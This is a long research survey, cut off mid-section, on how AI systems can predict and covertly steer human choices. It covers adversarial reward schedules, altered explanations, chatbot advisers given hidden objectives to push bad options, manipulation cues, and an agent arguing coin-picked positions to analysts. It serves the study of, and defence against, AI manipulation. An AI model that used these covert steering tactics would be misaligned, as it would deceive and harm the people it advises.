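Longer interviews are more useful, at least for predicting opinions. For *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, Park, Zou and colleagues (2024) interviewed 1,052 American adults for about two hours each and also gave them surveys. In the current version of the study, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 reads this material and answers other survey questions as that person would. Its answers matched the person's 72.8% of the time. With only demographic facts, they matched 60.4% of the time, hardly better than always picking the most common answer (59.3%). The participants themselves repeated 79.5% of their answers when they took the survey again two weeks later.

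However, the interviews and surveys didn't help the model predict what participants did with real money in five economic games that involved sharing, trusting and co-operating. The model's average error was 0.29 with the full material and 0.27 with demographic facts alone, compared with 0.21 from using people's own earlier choices as the prediction. The simulated people also behaved too rationally. The failure to predict these choices matters more for steering decisions than the success in predicting opinions.

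*Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (Peng, Gui and colleagues, 2025) reported even weaker results. It tested "digital twins", language models that imitate a particular person, in this case based on the person's answers to more than 500 questions. The people and their twins then took part in 19 new studies on subjects such as politics, privacy and luxury goods. The twins were 74.8% accurate, on a measure that gives partial credit for close answers. A twin that answers 6 on a seven-point scale when the person answered 5 scores 83%, and random answers score 63%. The same model scored 73.4% with no information about the person, and 74.6% with only 14 demographic facts.

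A stricter test is whether people who give higher answers than others have twins that do the same. The correlation was about 0.20 on average, so the twins' answers accounted for about 4% of the variation between people. *Large Language Models as Digital Twins* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion about personality questionnaires. In many cases the models had a low average error because their answers were close to the typical one.

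Park and colleagues probably did better partly because their survey covered politics, religion and family, subjects close to those in the interviews, while Peng and colleagues deliberately chose unfamiliar ones. If so, a description of a person helps most with questions close to that description. An adviser would predict a loan manager's decisions better from the manager's past loan decisions, which it would see anyway in its work, than from a description of the manager.

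### A hundred choices between two buttons

Dan and Loewenstein (2019), in *From choice architecture to choice engineering*, devised a task for comparing methods of steering. A participant chooses between two buttons 100 times and learns after each choice whether it earned a reward. The designer of the reward schedule tries to get the participant to press one button, the target, as often as possible. The designer must assign exactly 25 rewards to each button but chooses the turns on which they appear.

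Without that rule, the designer could easily succeed by always rewarding the target and never the other button. The designer instead has to exploit the fact that participants see only the result of the button they press. A reward placed behind the other button while the participant is pressing the target counts toward the 25, but the participant never sees it.

There are about 6 × 10^46 possible schedules, far too many to test on people, but a designer with a model of how people choose can search for a good schedule on a computer. Dan and Loewenstein demonstrated this with simulated participants that followed Q-learning, which was mentioned earlier as a way to train programs and which psychologists also use as a simple model of human learning. A Q-learner estimates what each button is worth and moves that estimate part of the way toward each new result. If the estimate is 0.4 and moves a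 fifth of the way, a reward of 1 raises it to 0.52. The learner usually presses the button with the higher estimate.

The researchers compared three reward schedules. They designed one for a Q-learner, which was the right model, and another for a different model of choice called CATIE. The third followed a rule of thumb based on the power of first impressions, with all the target button's rewards at the start and all the other button's at the end. The researchers also tried schedules that adapted to each participant's choices during the session.

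| Basis of the schedule | Target choices, schedule fixed in advance | Target choices, schedule adapts |
|---|---|---|
| The right model | 64% | 70% |
| The wrong model | 53% | 52% |
| Rule of thumb | 55% | not tested |

Pressing the buttons equally often would give 50%. The right model gave the designer a large advantage, but a wrong model did worse than the rule of thumb. Adapting to the participant helped only when the model was right. These figures come from simulated participants whose rule the designer either knew exactly or had wrong. Nobody knows the exact rule that real people follow.

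### Learning to steer by practising on a model

Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan (2020), in *Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making*, therefore had a neural network learn the rule from data. They used the same task and worked in three steps:

1. They trained a network to imitate people, using the records of 484 participants whom nobody had tried to steer with this system. The network reads each choice and its result, updates a summary of the session so far, and predicts the next choice.
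2. They froze that network and trained a second one, the "adversary", to steer it. The adversary decides where to put the rewards and scores a point whenever the simulated person presses the target. It practised for hundreds of thousands of training steps, which would have been impractical with real people.
3. They tried the adversary on 157 new participants. During each session, the first network followed the real person's choices and passed its summary to the adversary, which used it to place the next rewards.

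The new participants pressed the target 70% of the time, 20 percentage points more than if they had pressed the buttons equally often. The adviser with full control in Xu and Dean's theory would have succeeded 100% of the time, but it faced a judge whose choices had no randomness, and the adviser did not have to assign a quota of rewards to the wrong answer.

The researchers watched the adversary play against the simulated people. It typically began by rewarding the target button repeatedly. Once the simulated person had settled on the target, it used up the other button's rewards when the person was unlikely to see them. It then rewarded the target only some of the time, which kept the person pressing it and saved rewards for later. If the person pressed the other button, the adversary rewarded the target more often for a while.

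Some simulated people tended to try the other button, find nothing and go straight back to the target. Without being programmed with any of these tactics, the adversary learned to put a reward behind the other button on the turn when they went back.

Steering worked less well on real people than on the model, which had chosen the target 76.4% of the time. Dezfouli and colleagues suggest that the new participants may have differed from the original 484. They also note that the adversary looks for unusual sequences of rewards because those shift choices, but the model learned from ordinary sequences and may be wrong about unusual ones. A steering system will tend to find and rely on its model's mistakes, so success in simulation is likely to overstate success with people.

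### Causing mistakes and exploiting trust

Dezfouli and colleagues used the same method to make people err more often. Participants saw 350 shapes in quick succession and had to press the space bar for one kind, such as an orange circle, but not for another, such as a blue triangle. Only a tenth of the shapes were the kind to ignore. When these appeared at random points in the sequence, people made 9.5 errors on average. When the adversary chose where to place them, 139 new participants averaged 11.7 errors, about 23% more.

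The adversary spread the rare shapes throughout the session but put more of them toward the end, when people were more likely to press by mistake. Putting them all at the end would probably have failed, since people would have become alert. The adversary had no information about the individual player, so the extra errors came from a weakness that many people share.

The third task was a ten-round trust game in which people played the investor and the adversary played the trustee. In each round, the investor received 20 units of money and could send any part of it to the trustee. The experimenters tripled whatever the investor sent, and the trustee decided how much of the tripled amount to return.

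Dezfouli and colleagues trained one adversary to earn as much as possible. It repaid investors generously at first, especially cautious ones, and people tend to invest more after a generous repayment. It then cut its repayments sharply and returned nothing in the last round, when the investor's trust could no longer earn it anything. It earned significantly more than a trustee that made random repayments.

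The researchers trained another adversary to make the two players' total earnings as equal as possible. If someone invested 10 units, which became 30, it returned about 10, leaving both players with 20 for the round. It left a smaller gap between the players' earnings than random repayments did. Like the other adversary, it made large repayments early on to encourage investment, so the first few rounds were a poor guide to what either adversary was trained to do.

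### The competition

Dan and Loewenstein had published their task and invited researchers to submit reward schedules based on either a mathematical model or a psychological idea. Some schedules were fixed in advance, and others adapted to each participant. The organisers tested them on 3,521 people, each of whom faced one schedule. The results appeared in two 2025 papers whose conclusions about which approach won seem to conflict.

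*Using an algorithmic approach to shape human decision-making through attraction to patterns* (Shani-Narkiss, Eitam and Amsalem, 2025) describes an adaptive system that beat every other entry. It was based on the idea that people like regularity and will stick with a button whose rewards follow a pattern. It had no fitted model of how people learn. The target button gave a reward on every second press at first, then on every third, fourth and fifth, and the interval shortened again toward the end. If the participant tried the other button, the pattern stopped until they returned to the target.

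The system also had to assign all 25 of the other button's rewards. It placed some on turns when the target would also pay out and the participant seemed committed to the target, and left the rest for the end of the session. On average, the 262 people who faced one of its two versions pressed the target 69.8% of the time.

The participants' preference for the target reinforced itself. They rarely tried the other button and seldom found a reward when they did, so it seemed worse to them, although both buttons had the same number of rewards. Sticking to the target cost them money. Those who divided their presses fairly evenly found 28 rewards on average, while the rest found 24.6.

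Shani-Narkiss and colleagues say they don't know exactly why the system worked. Participants may have enjoyed the regularity, felt more in control, or disliked the uncertainty of the other button. The hidden rewards may also have caused much of the effect, as they did for the adversary that Dezfouli and colleagues trained.

The organisers' own paper, *Behavior engineering using quantitative reinforcement learning models* (Dan, Plonsky and Loewenstein, 2025), instead reports that the mathematical approach was the most successful. According to Hebrew University's *Beyond intuition* (2025), the best schedule used CATIE, which had served as the wrong model in the 2019 simulations. CATIE combines several tendencies, including inertia, exploration and sensitivity to trends. The CATIE schedule did significantly better than those based on Q-learning or psychological intuition.

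The most likely explanation for the disagreement is that the organisers' paper covers only the schedules fixed in advance, the subject of an earlier draft they released in 2023. Shani-Narkiss and colleagues report that their two versions scored about 5 percentage points higher than the best fixed schedule, which implies that the fixed schedule scored about 65%. If that schedule was CATIE, each paper is correct about its own part of the competition.

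### Altered explanations

People who press unlabelled buttons have only the rewards to guide them. In *Utilizing Human Behavior Modeling to Manipulate Explanations in AI-Assisted Decision Making* (2024), Zhuoyan Li and Ming Yin, who also co-wrote *Decoding AI's Nudge*, tested a form of steering closer to everyday AI advice. Their participants made judgements, such as whether a defendant would reoffend, with help from an AI system that gave a recommendation and explained which facts had mattered most.

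Li and Yin first trained a model to predict a person's decision from the case, the recommendation and the explanation. They then searched for an explanation that the model predicted would lead to the target decision, and showed it to people in place of the real one. For example, a system might predict that a defendant will reoffend, based mainly on several earlier convictions. An altered explanation could give most of the weight to the defendant's age instead. A participant may find this less convincing and so be more likely to reject the prediction.

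The altered explanations moved people's decisions toward the targets, both when the aim was to help them decide well and when it was to mislead them. Participants often did not notice anything odd.

In Xu and Dean's model, the adviser steers by reporting a false number, which an auditor could discover by comparing it with the system's real estimate. An adviser that alters only its explanations can leave every recommendation unchanged, so an auditor would have to check whether each explanation matched how the system reached its answer, which is much harder. The participants' task was also closer to a judge's work than pressing buttons is, although their decisions did not affect any defendant's freedom.

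### Does better prediction mean better steering?

The fixed schedules give the clearest evidence that steering works better with a more suitable model of the chooser. Schedules designed with CATIE produced more target choices from real people than those designed with Q-learning, while the Q-learning schedules worked better on simulated Q-learners. Dezfouli and colleagues found a similar pattern when they swapped their adversaries. The adversary trained against people got a simulated Q-learner to choose the target only 55% of the time, and the one trained against Q-learners got 58% from the network that imitated people. Both scored above 73% against the opponents they had trained on.

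The pattern-based system complicates this, since its designers had a good idea about people but no fitted model. It did about as well as the adversary of Dezfouli and colleagues, which needed hundreds of participants' records and a great deal of training. The two were tested on different groups of people, so the near tie at 70% may be partly a coincidence. The pattern-based system also beat the CATIE schedule, but it could respond to each participant's choices, which a fixed schedule can't do. In the 2019 simulations, being able to adapt gained 6 points for a designer with the right model. That is about as large as the pattern-based system's lead, so we can't tell from the competition whether the idea about patterns was better than the CATIE model.

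A model's average accuracy can also be the wrong thing to measure, since a model can score well just by predicting that people will repeat their earlier choices. Dan and colleagues propose judging models of human choice by how well they can be used to shape behaviour, rather than by how well they fit existing data.

A limit on how well people's choices can be predicted does not limit how well they can be steered. When Oh and Gobet trained models of very different sizes, the models scored similarly in familiar experiments, perhaps because the remaining variation in people's choices was random. Someone who is equally likely to press either of two buttons is as hard to predict as possible, but may be easy to steer. In the student-aid experiment that Athey and colleagues analysed, reminders helped most among students with a middling chance of applying.

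### Small stakes

Participants in the competition earned 40 cents for taking part and one cent for each reward. Those who divided their presses evenly and those who didn't differed in earnings by only about three cents, so people had little reason to wonder whether the other button might be better. None of these experiments tested whether higher pay would make people look harder.

The task also leaves out most of what goes into a serious decision. The two buttons are identical, so nobody starts with a reason to prefer either. Participants can't consult a colleague, read a file or take a day to think. The system controls every reward, and the participant gets immediate feedback 100 times in a few minutes. An adviser to a judge doesn't control the rewards, and the judge may never learn how a decision turned out and won't make 100 nearly identical ones in a row.

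In one respect, steering is harder in this task than outside the laboratory. The designer must reward both buttons equally, but a company that wants customers to choose one product can discount only that product. Shani-Narkiss and colleagues also chose many details of their system arbitrarily, and think a better version could produce a stronger effect.

The paper compares its result with those of ordinary nudges. The pattern-based system had a Cohen's d of 1.16, a very large effect. A review of published nudge experiments estimated an average effect of 0.04 after correcting for journals' tendency to publish successes. The two figures measure different techniques, but the gap is a reason not to assume that an effect from a tightly controlled task will hold elsewhere.

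The participants didn't know that anyone was trying to steer them. Someone who did know could have tossed a coin before every press. That would have kept the target's share to about half and earned 25 rewards on average, almost exactly what people earned under the pattern-based system. Unlike a judge who ignores a good adviser, a participant would have lost nothing by ignoring the rewards, because they contained no useful advice.

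## Conversation experiments with the public

In the button experiments, the system could steer people only by placing rewards. A chatbot can also give reasons, answer objections and ask about someone's circumstances while appearing to help. Researchers measure how much such conversations influence people by randomly assigning members of the public to different advisers and comparing the participants' opinions or choices afterwards.

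### Advisers with a hidden objective

Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, gave 233 people an AI adviser for three everyday decisions each. They built three versions of the adviser from OpenAI's GPT-4o model:

- The neutral version had instructions to give unbiased help that served the user.
- The hidden-objective version had instructions to make the user prefer a particular bad option. It would score 100 points for that option, 50 for any other bad option and 0 for the best one.
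- The tactics version had the same objective and scoring, plus a list of established manipulation tactics such as charm, guilt and urgency.

Some participants made financial decisions, choosing a fitness tracker, a weight-loss medication and an online clothing shop. The others decided how to handle low self-esteem, a fight with a close friend and criticism at work. Each decision had four options, and the researchers designed one to be the best. The bad financial options were a suspiciously cheap product that might not exist, a product with unnecessary features that broke the user's budget, and a low-priced product with a costly subscription. The bad emotional options were avoiding the problem, venting without reflection, and self-blame. Participants rated all four options, talked with the adviser for at least ten turns, and rated them again.

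The final version of the study appeared in the journal *PNAS* in September 2026. According to Nonalgorithmic's *The AI steered them wrong and they still called it helpful* (2026), the two advisers with a hidden objective multiplied the odds of preferring a worse option by roughly 5 to 8. For example, if 20% of people preferred a worse option after talking with the neutral adviser (odds of 0.25), multiplying those odds by five would raise the share to 56% (odds of 1.25). The actual increases were as large as 38 percentage points in the financial scenarios and 20 in the emotional ones.

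Most people still called these advisers helpful. The table gives the shares who did so, from the final version, and the shares who mentioned a possible hidden motive without being asked, from the 2025 version.

| Adviser | Helpful (financial) | Helpful (emotional) | Mentioned a hidden motive (financial) | Mentioned a hidden motive (emotional) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 97.5% | 87.2% | 0% | 2.5% |
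| Hidden objective | 86.8% | 86.5% | 13.2% | 8.1% |
| Hidden objective and tactics | 78.9% | 75.6% | 28.9% | 9.7% |

Each group had only about 39 people, so one person's answer changes a figure by more than 2 points. Still, all three advisers would have done well in a satisfaction survey.

Adding the tactics didn't reliably increase the adviser's effect, and in the financial scenarios more people became suspicious of it. Most of the tactics were pleasant. The adviser tried to make the user feel good in 30% of its replies about purchases and 46% of its replies about emotional problems. It used guilt in only 2% and 5% of these replies, respectively, and invented information in 4% and 2%.

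The decisions were hypothetical and the products had no brand names, so participants had little information and no stake in the outcome. In the 2025 version, more than a quarter of financial decisions moved toward a bad option even after a conversation with the neutral adviser, so the comparison between advisers is more informative than the total number of bad choices. However, the researchers excluded people with mental or physical health conditions, some of whom might have been easier to manipulate.

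In *AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making* (Greubel, Guhling and Herweg, 2026), participants chose between two virtual index funds, one of which strictly dominated the other, so no sensible investor would pick the worse one. A chatbot that promoted the better fund raised the share of people choosing it by over 20 percentage points, while one that promoted the worse fund lowered that share by almost 30 points. The share choosing the better fund therefore differed by about 50 points depending on which fund the chatbot promoted.

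### How often a model manipulates and how well it works

If a hidden objective is enough to steer people, counting a model's manipulative phrases may be a poor way to measure the danger. Akbulut and colleagues measured the phrases and their effects separately in nine studies of Google's Gemini 3 Pro with 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India.

*Propensity* is how often the model manipulates. Akbulut and colleagues calculated it as the share of replies with at least one of eight manipulative cues. The cues included appeals to fear or guilt, attacks on an out-group, false promises and false urgency. *Efficacy* is how much more often people changed their beliefs or acted after a conversation than after reading one-sided information cards.

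Both AI advisers in these studies had a covert goal, such as getting someone to oppose a policy. The first had instructions to use the manipulative cues, and the second not to deceive anyone or make up information. In conversations about public policy, the first adviser used at least one cue in 30.3% of its replies, and the second still did so in 8.8%.

After the conversation, participants could act on their opinion. Those who had discussed a policy could sign a petition or give part of their bonus to a campaign group. In the finance studies, they could stake a bonus on the mix of funds they had chosen. In the health studies, they could give up part of their bonus for a trial of a food supplement. The campaign groups, funds and supplements were fictional, but participants didn't know that until the end.

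| Topic | AI conversation compared with cards | Effect of instructions to manipulate |
|---|---|---|
| Public policy | More people changed their opinions or agreed to sign a petition, but donations didn't rise significantly | No significant difference |
| Finance | More people changed their investments and staked their bonus | More people strengthened an existing preference, but no more reversed one or staked money |
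| Health | Mixed effects on preferences, and no significant effect on actions | More people reversed their preference |

In the policy studies, using cues in more than three times as many replies did not measurably benefit the adviser. The researchers counted cues only for that topic, so for finance and health we know which adviser had instructions to manipulate but not how often it did.

Some cues may have backfired. People whose adviser appealed to fear or guilt were less likely to move in its direction, while attacks on an out-group and attempts to make people doubt their surroundings were associated with more movement. These are only correlations, and the model may have appealed to fear when someone was already resisting.

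The AI was most effective in finance and least effective in health. Participants found the health adviser more repetitive and less knowledgeable, perhaps because of its built-in safeguards. The health cards, which looked like reviews from other users, were also unusually persuasive, and this made the comparison harder for the AI. The weaker result in health therefore doesn't necessarily mean that people are more careful about their health.

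Outcomes in India differed significantly from those in Britain or the United States in 22 of 24 comparisons, while most comparisons between Britain and the United States showed no significant difference. On health and policy, Indian participants were less likely to strengthen their beliefs but more likely to act. A company that tested its model only by asking British users their opinions could therefore miss an effect on what Indian users do.

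A company could also train a model to avoid all eight cues and find that it influenced people about as much as before. Removing the cues would still spare users some unpleasant treatment, but the covert goal would remain.

### AI against professional persuaders

A shift of 20 or 30 points is hard to judge without knowing what a skilled human could achieve. Over two years, the UK government's AI Security Institute has run dozens of studies on how AI influences people, with over 80,000 participants. Its *What have we learnt about how AI systems can influence people?* (2026) reports that AI systems can outperform human experts at changing people's views in short text conversations.

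In *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (June 2026), Hackenburg and colleagues found that AI was more persuasive than debate champions and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations. The donation result is particularly important because it measured what people did, and giving money is a bigger commitment than changing an answer on an opinion survey.

The canvassing figure is a ratio, so it doesn't show how much money the canvassers or the AI raised. It would be the same if canvassers raised an extra £1 per person and the AI raised an extra £3, or if the amounts were £10 and £30.

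Greubel and colleagues also compared their chatbot with human advisers, who had a financial incentive to promote a particular fund. The humans moved people toward it, but significantly less than the chatbot did.

Typed conversation gives AI at least one advantage, because a chatbot can write much faster than a person. In an experiment on charitable giving, reported in *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (Maier, Wong and colleagues, 2026), AI advisers wrote an average of 525 words in about four minutes, while human advisers wrote 65 in about five. Someone talking face to face can say far more than 65 words in that time, and can also respond to the listener's expression. Text experiments in which AI outperforms human experts may therefore overstate the advantage it would have in a face-to-face conversation.

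### A donation that advice didn't change

Maier and colleagues also measured real donations, but they found no effect. They told participants that they had entered a lottery for £97 and asked how much of the prize they would give to the Against Malaria Foundation if they won. The winner's decision was binding. Some participants first discussed the decision with ChatGPT-5.5, some with another participant, and some got no advice. About 150 of the 572 people in the study served as the human advisers.

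People who talked with the AI gave an average of £25.80, those who got human advice gave £28.30, and those who got no advice gave £30.40. None of the differences was statistically significant.

This appears to clash with the canvassing result. The most likely explanation is that the AI wasn't trying to raise money. It was told only that someone would ask for advice about the donation and that it should stay on the subject. When the AI suggested an amount, the average was £36.70, almost the same as the human advisers' £35.90.

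The AI seems to have adapted to the participants more than they adapted to it. When the researchers put the decision to the same model without a conversation, it gave the whole £97 to charity in all 20 attempts. In conversation, 87% of the AI advisers endorsed what the person was doing and none challenged it outright, while 47% of the human advisers endorsed it. The amount people had in mind before the conversation accounted for about two-thirds of the variation in what they finally gave.

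Other experiments support this explanation. Sabour and colleagues used the same underlying model for all their advisers, but the advisers' effect depended heavily on whether they had a hidden objective. In the fund experiment, changing which fund the chatbot promoted reversed the effect. A more direct test would be to repeat the lottery experiment with ChatGPT-5.5 instructed to raise as much as possible.

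The use of real money can't explain the conflicting results, because the canvassing study used real donations too. Real money may still make people harder to influence, since Akbulut and colleagues found that conversations about policy changed opinions without significantly increasing donations. The difference between the human advisers doesn't help explain the conflict either, because Maier and colleagues used ordinary participants, who should be easier for an AI to beat than professional canvassers.

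The lottery experiment was also too small to detect a modest effect. Its results are compatible with AI advice lowering donations by about £10 or raising them by about £1, compared with no advice. They make a large increase unlikely, but they don't show that the advice had no influence.

Participants rated the AI as much more rational, trustworthy and convincing than the human advisers (Cohen's d of about 0.9), but there was no similar difference in donations. People who thought their adviser, AI or human, agreed with them tended to see it as less manipulative. An adviser with a hidden objective might exploit this by agreeing with someone on everything except the decision it wants to influence.

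People can follow a chatbot's advice at high rates even when it does little to steer them. Poonsiriwong, Archiwaranguprok and colleagues (2026), in *AI Watchdog*, cite a British trial with 6,474 participants in which up to 79% followed a chatbot's advice on health, careers or relationships after a single conversation. If the chatbot mostly recommended what people were already inclined to do, as the donation adviser did, many would have done it without the advice.

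### What makes a chatbot persuasive

In earlier work, the AI Security Institute tested 19 AI models on more than 700 political issues, with over 76,000 participants (Hackenburg and colleagues, *The levers of political persuasion with conversational artificial intelligence*, *Science*, 2025). The most persuasive models were those whose replies contained the most factual claims.

Extra training aimed at persuasion made models up to 51% more persuasive, and better instructions made them up to 27% more so. These figures are relative, so a 51% improvement would turn a shift of 10 percentage points into one of about 15. Using a larger model or giving it information about the user made less difference.

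The methods that made models more persuasive also made them less accurate. A model instructed or trained to supply as many supporting facts as possible may run out of true ones and start supplying false ones. Listeners cannot tell from the conversation when this happens, because a false statistic can look as precise as a true one.

Akbulut and colleagues also cite a 2025 study by Lin and colleagues, in which AI persuaded voters in the United States, Canada and Poland by presenting relevant facts and evidence. Persuasion through facts is more reassuring than persuasion through fear or guilt, since people can check facts. But true facts can mislead if the adviser chooses them to favour one side, as in Moore and colleagues' policy game.

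The size of the effect varies between experiments. *Measuring AI Systems' Ability to Influence Humans* (Gausen, 2025) put it at 12 to 16 percentage points for leading models, based on research at the AI Security Institute.

### Does personal information help?

The *Science* study found that giving models information about the user made them only slightly more persuasive in political conversations, even though a steering system works by predicting how someone will respond. Akbulut and colleagues contrast this with a 2024 study by Matz and colleagues, which found that AI-written messages tailored to a reader's psychological profile were significantly more persuasive than untailored ones.

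Both results could be right. The writer of a single message has to guess what the reader cares about, and a profile improves the guess. In a conversation, the person can say what they care about, and even a model with no profile can respond to it, so a profile helps less.

Another possible reason is that general facts about a person do little to predict their next choice, as Binz and colleagues found. A record of the person's past decisions would be a better basis for personalisation, but most of these experiments haven't tested that.

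Sabour and colleagues' experiment can't settle the question, because all the advisers, including the neutral one, received the participant's results from a short personality test. The hidden-objective adviser was also told to consider the weaknesses associated with the participant's traits, but its effect might have been just as large without that instruction.

A benefit that is small on average could also be large for a few people, like the vulnerable patients in the therapy simulation by Williams and colleagues. Even if personal information doesn't improve the argument, it can help a persuader choose whom to approach, as it could with the student-aid reminders.

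### Hidden persuasion and the passage of time

In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (November 2026) tested whether a chatbot people use regularly can move their opinions further than the 10 or 20 points possible in one conversation. In the experiment, which had 3,160 participants, a chatbot covertly argued against its users' views on an economic policy whenever the topic came up over eight weeks. The covert arguments moved opinion by the equivalent of 1 percentage point, while a single openly persuasive conversation moved it by 21.

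The two conditions differed in how much argument people heard, as well as in whether they knew its purpose, so the comparison doesn't show that secrecy makes persuasion weaker. The chatbot in the open conversation could argue about the policy throughout. The covert one could do so only when the topic came up, and someone who uses a chatbot for recipes and emails may seldom mention economic policy.

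When the conversation is about the decision itself, neither hiding an AI system's purpose nor disclosing it seems to weaken the system's influence much. The advisers that Sabour and colleagues tested hid their objective and still had large effects. Greubel and colleagues told some participants that the chatbot came from a bank with a stake in their choice, and its influence was just as strong.

Writing tools can also influence people covertly, without any conversation. Neuroscience News' *AI Autocomplete Covertly Shifts Human Opinions* describes experiments in which more than 2,500 people wrote about issues such as the death penalty and fracking. Some received AI suggestions for continuing their sentences, which favoured one side. Their essays and their opinions afterwards leaned toward that side. Dolan (2026) notes in *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important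 topics* that people were often unaware of this influence.

The hidden-objective advisers and the autocomplete program both reached people while they were concentrating on the issue, which may explain why they worked better than occasional remarks over eight weeks. A person who asks an AI for advice on a particular decision is probably easier to steer on that decision than someone who uses it for unrelated tasks.

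In the *Science* study, between 36% and 42% of the original persuasive effect remained a month after participants talked with GPT-4o. A shift of 10 percentage points would therefore shrink to about 4 in that time. This fading would make no difference to a decision made soon after the conversation, such as a purchase or a vote the next day.

An eight-week trial of political arguments also doesn't test whether people become attached to a chatbot and give its advice more weight. Gausen describes longer studies in which people sought more AI companionship while enjoying it less. People became most attached to chatbots that moderately encouraged a relationship. Such attachment could make people easier to persuade later, but their growing use of a companion chatbot isn't itself evidence that it can change their politics.

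### Noticing manipulation and resisting it

One defence is to warn people. Poonsiriwong and colleagues built AI Watchdog, a browser tool that monitors a conversation with a chatbot and uses an animated dog to alert the user to manipulation. It looks for five patterns: flattery or excessive agreement, favouring a brand, pretending to have human feelings or experiences, slipping in content the user didn't ask for, and giving harmful guidance.

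The researchers tested it with 150 people, who used a chatbot to plan a trip and do research for a work presentation. The chatbot used these patterns at set points. One group had no protection. Two groups learned about the patterns beforehand, an approach called *prebunking*, and the tool warned another two whenever it detected one. Within each pair, one group also had to respond to the tool's prompts before continuing, which was meant to make them think harder.

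To measure noticing, the researchers let participants flag suspicious replies. Four out of five people never flagged a manipulative reply, and people's own reports of how aware they had been didn't differ significantly between groups. To measure resistance, they recorded how often people followed the manipulative recommendations:

| Protection | Recommendations followed |
|---|---|
| None | 71.7% |
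| Warning at the moment of manipulation | 53.7% |
| The same warning, with a required response | 63.0% |

Only the simple warning made a statistically significant difference. Neither form of prebunking did, and making people respond to the warning brought no clear benefit.

So the simple warning helped people resist without making them measurably better at noticing. They may have noticed more than they flagged, since someone who has just seen the tool's warning has little reason to flag the same reply. But that wouldn't explain why they didn't report greater awareness afterwards.

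People flagged flattery and excessive agreement as suspicious only 4% of the time and followed the accompanying recommendations 77% of the time. They flagged claims to have human feelings 14% of the time but still followed the accompanying recommendations 73.3% of the time.

Each group had about 30 people, so the 18-point drop needs confirmation in a larger study. Some participants would probably have chosen the recommended options anyway, so neither 71.7% nor 53.7% measures the manipulation's effect. A warning is useful only if people still accept good advice, and a tool that made them reject all advice would also lower the 71.7% figure.

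People can also notice manipulation without resisting it. Poonsiriwong and colleagues cite an experiment in which participants recognised that an assistant was steering them toward a product but often chose it anyway. In another, fewer than a quarter of shoppers noticed the steering, and labelling the products as "Sponsored" didn't significantly reduce its effect. Disclosing the bank's interest didn't protect investors in the fund experiment either. "Simply being transparent about the use of AI is therefore not enough," Herweg said in a press release from the University of Bayreuth (2026), which called for monitoring and audits of such systems' objectives. In the autocomplete experiments, people's opinions shifted even when researchers warned them beforehand or told them afterwards that the suggestions were biased.

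Unlike the suspicious judge in Xu and Dean's model, shoppers who see a "Sponsored" label don't know exactly how the adviser's aims differ from theirs. The label shows that someone has an interest, but not which claims are misleading or how much to discount them. A warning on a particular reply is more specific, which may be why it worked better.

Prebunking has a better record outside conversations. Poonsiriwong and colleagues cite an analysis of 33 experiments, with 37,075 participants, in which prebunking helped people tell reliable information from unreliable information without making them distrust everything. But in five studies, people who had learned to recognise emotional manipulation were no better at judging what was true unless they were also reminded to think about accuracy.

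Even a good warning may become less effective with repetition. Research on computer security shows that people gradually stop paying attention to warnings they see often, although changing a warning's appearance slows this. Warning tools can also make mistakes, and experiments have found that a faulty automatic fact-checker can turn people away from accurate information.

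## Experiments with experts and officials

Most participants in the conversation experiments knew little about the subject and had no professional duty to get the answer right. Experts with such a duty might be harder to steer. In October 2026 the AI company Anthropic published *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, by Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin, a randomised trial that tested this on 50 professional data analysts. The analysts worked with an AI agent whose opinions the researchers had set by coin toss, and they chose the option the coin had picked in 86% of their analytical decisions. Some studies of judges, doctors and civil servants have found much weaker effects, partly because they measured influence differently.

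### Four choices and a recommendation

The analysts' client was a fictional farming co-operative that subsidised an advice service for its members. About 40% of the farms had signed up. The board wanted to know whether to extend the service to every farm or end it, and the test was whether the service raised productivity by about 3% to 4%. The board didn't define productivity.

Before estimating the effect, each analyst had to make four choices, each between two defensible options. *AI advice and expert judgment* (Turner, 2026) lists them in full. The last column of the table gives the share of analysts who chose the option their agent favoured, as reported in *现实版“思想钢印”！Anthropic惊悚实验曝光，86%顶尖专家关键决策被AI控制* (新智元, 2026).

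| Choice | One option | The other option | Matched the agent's lean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measure of productivity | Crop yield per hectare | Yield per unit of operating cost | 92% |
| Weight of each farm | All farms equal | Larger producers count for more | 90% |
| Method of comparison | Difference-in-differences | Adjusted levels | 82% |
| Farms covered | Only those that signed up | The whole membership | 81% |

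Difference-in-differences compares changes over time. If yields rose 6% on farms that signed up and 2% on the others, the service's estimated effect is 4 percentage points. The adjusted-levels method compares the two groups' productivity after adjusting for known differences. A competent analyst could defend either method, though the first misleads if the farms that signed up were already improving faster, and the second if the groups differ in unrecorded ways.

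The agent was Claude Code, a program that writes and runs code on request, using the Claude Opus 4.8 model. For each analyst, the researchers used virtual coin tosses to pick an option for each of the four choices and for the final recommendation. In hidden instructions, they told the agent to treat the selected option as its own view, raise it at the right moment and make the best case the data allowed. They forbade it to lie, invent data or hide unwelcome results, and let it change its view if the data clearly contradicted that view. The agent had no model of the individual analyst, so the trial tested honest argument for a hidden target without the prediction step of the loop.

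The follow rate of 86% is 36 points above chance, so analysts chose an option 72 points more often when the agent favoured it than when it favoured the alternative (95% confidence interval, 60 to 83 points). If nobody chose an option just because the agent opposed it, 72 decisions in 100 would have gone the other way had the coin landed differently. The other 28 would have been the same either way, and half of them matched the coin by chance, which brings the total to 86.

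The 86% is a share of decisions. The subheading of *Expert Judgement Can Be Easily Hacked by AI, Anthropic Study Finds* (Wright, 2026) wrongly gives it as a share of participants. The two can differ because an analyst could follow the agent on three choices and overrule it on the fourth.

Many analysts probably had no opinion for the agent to change. KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026) reports that in 77% of the decisions, the agent gave its view before the analyst had taken a position. In 39%, the analyst neither took a position nor asked about alternatives.

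But in 38 cases the analyst had already taken a side. Analysts switched 60% of the time when the agent disagreed with them, compared with 6% when it agreed. One analyst spent more than 40 minutes reading the background material and writing a plan, then asked the agent to carry it out. The agent wrote the code and argued for changing two of the main choices. The analyst replied, "Okay, let use you recomendation."

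### How the small choices settled the large one

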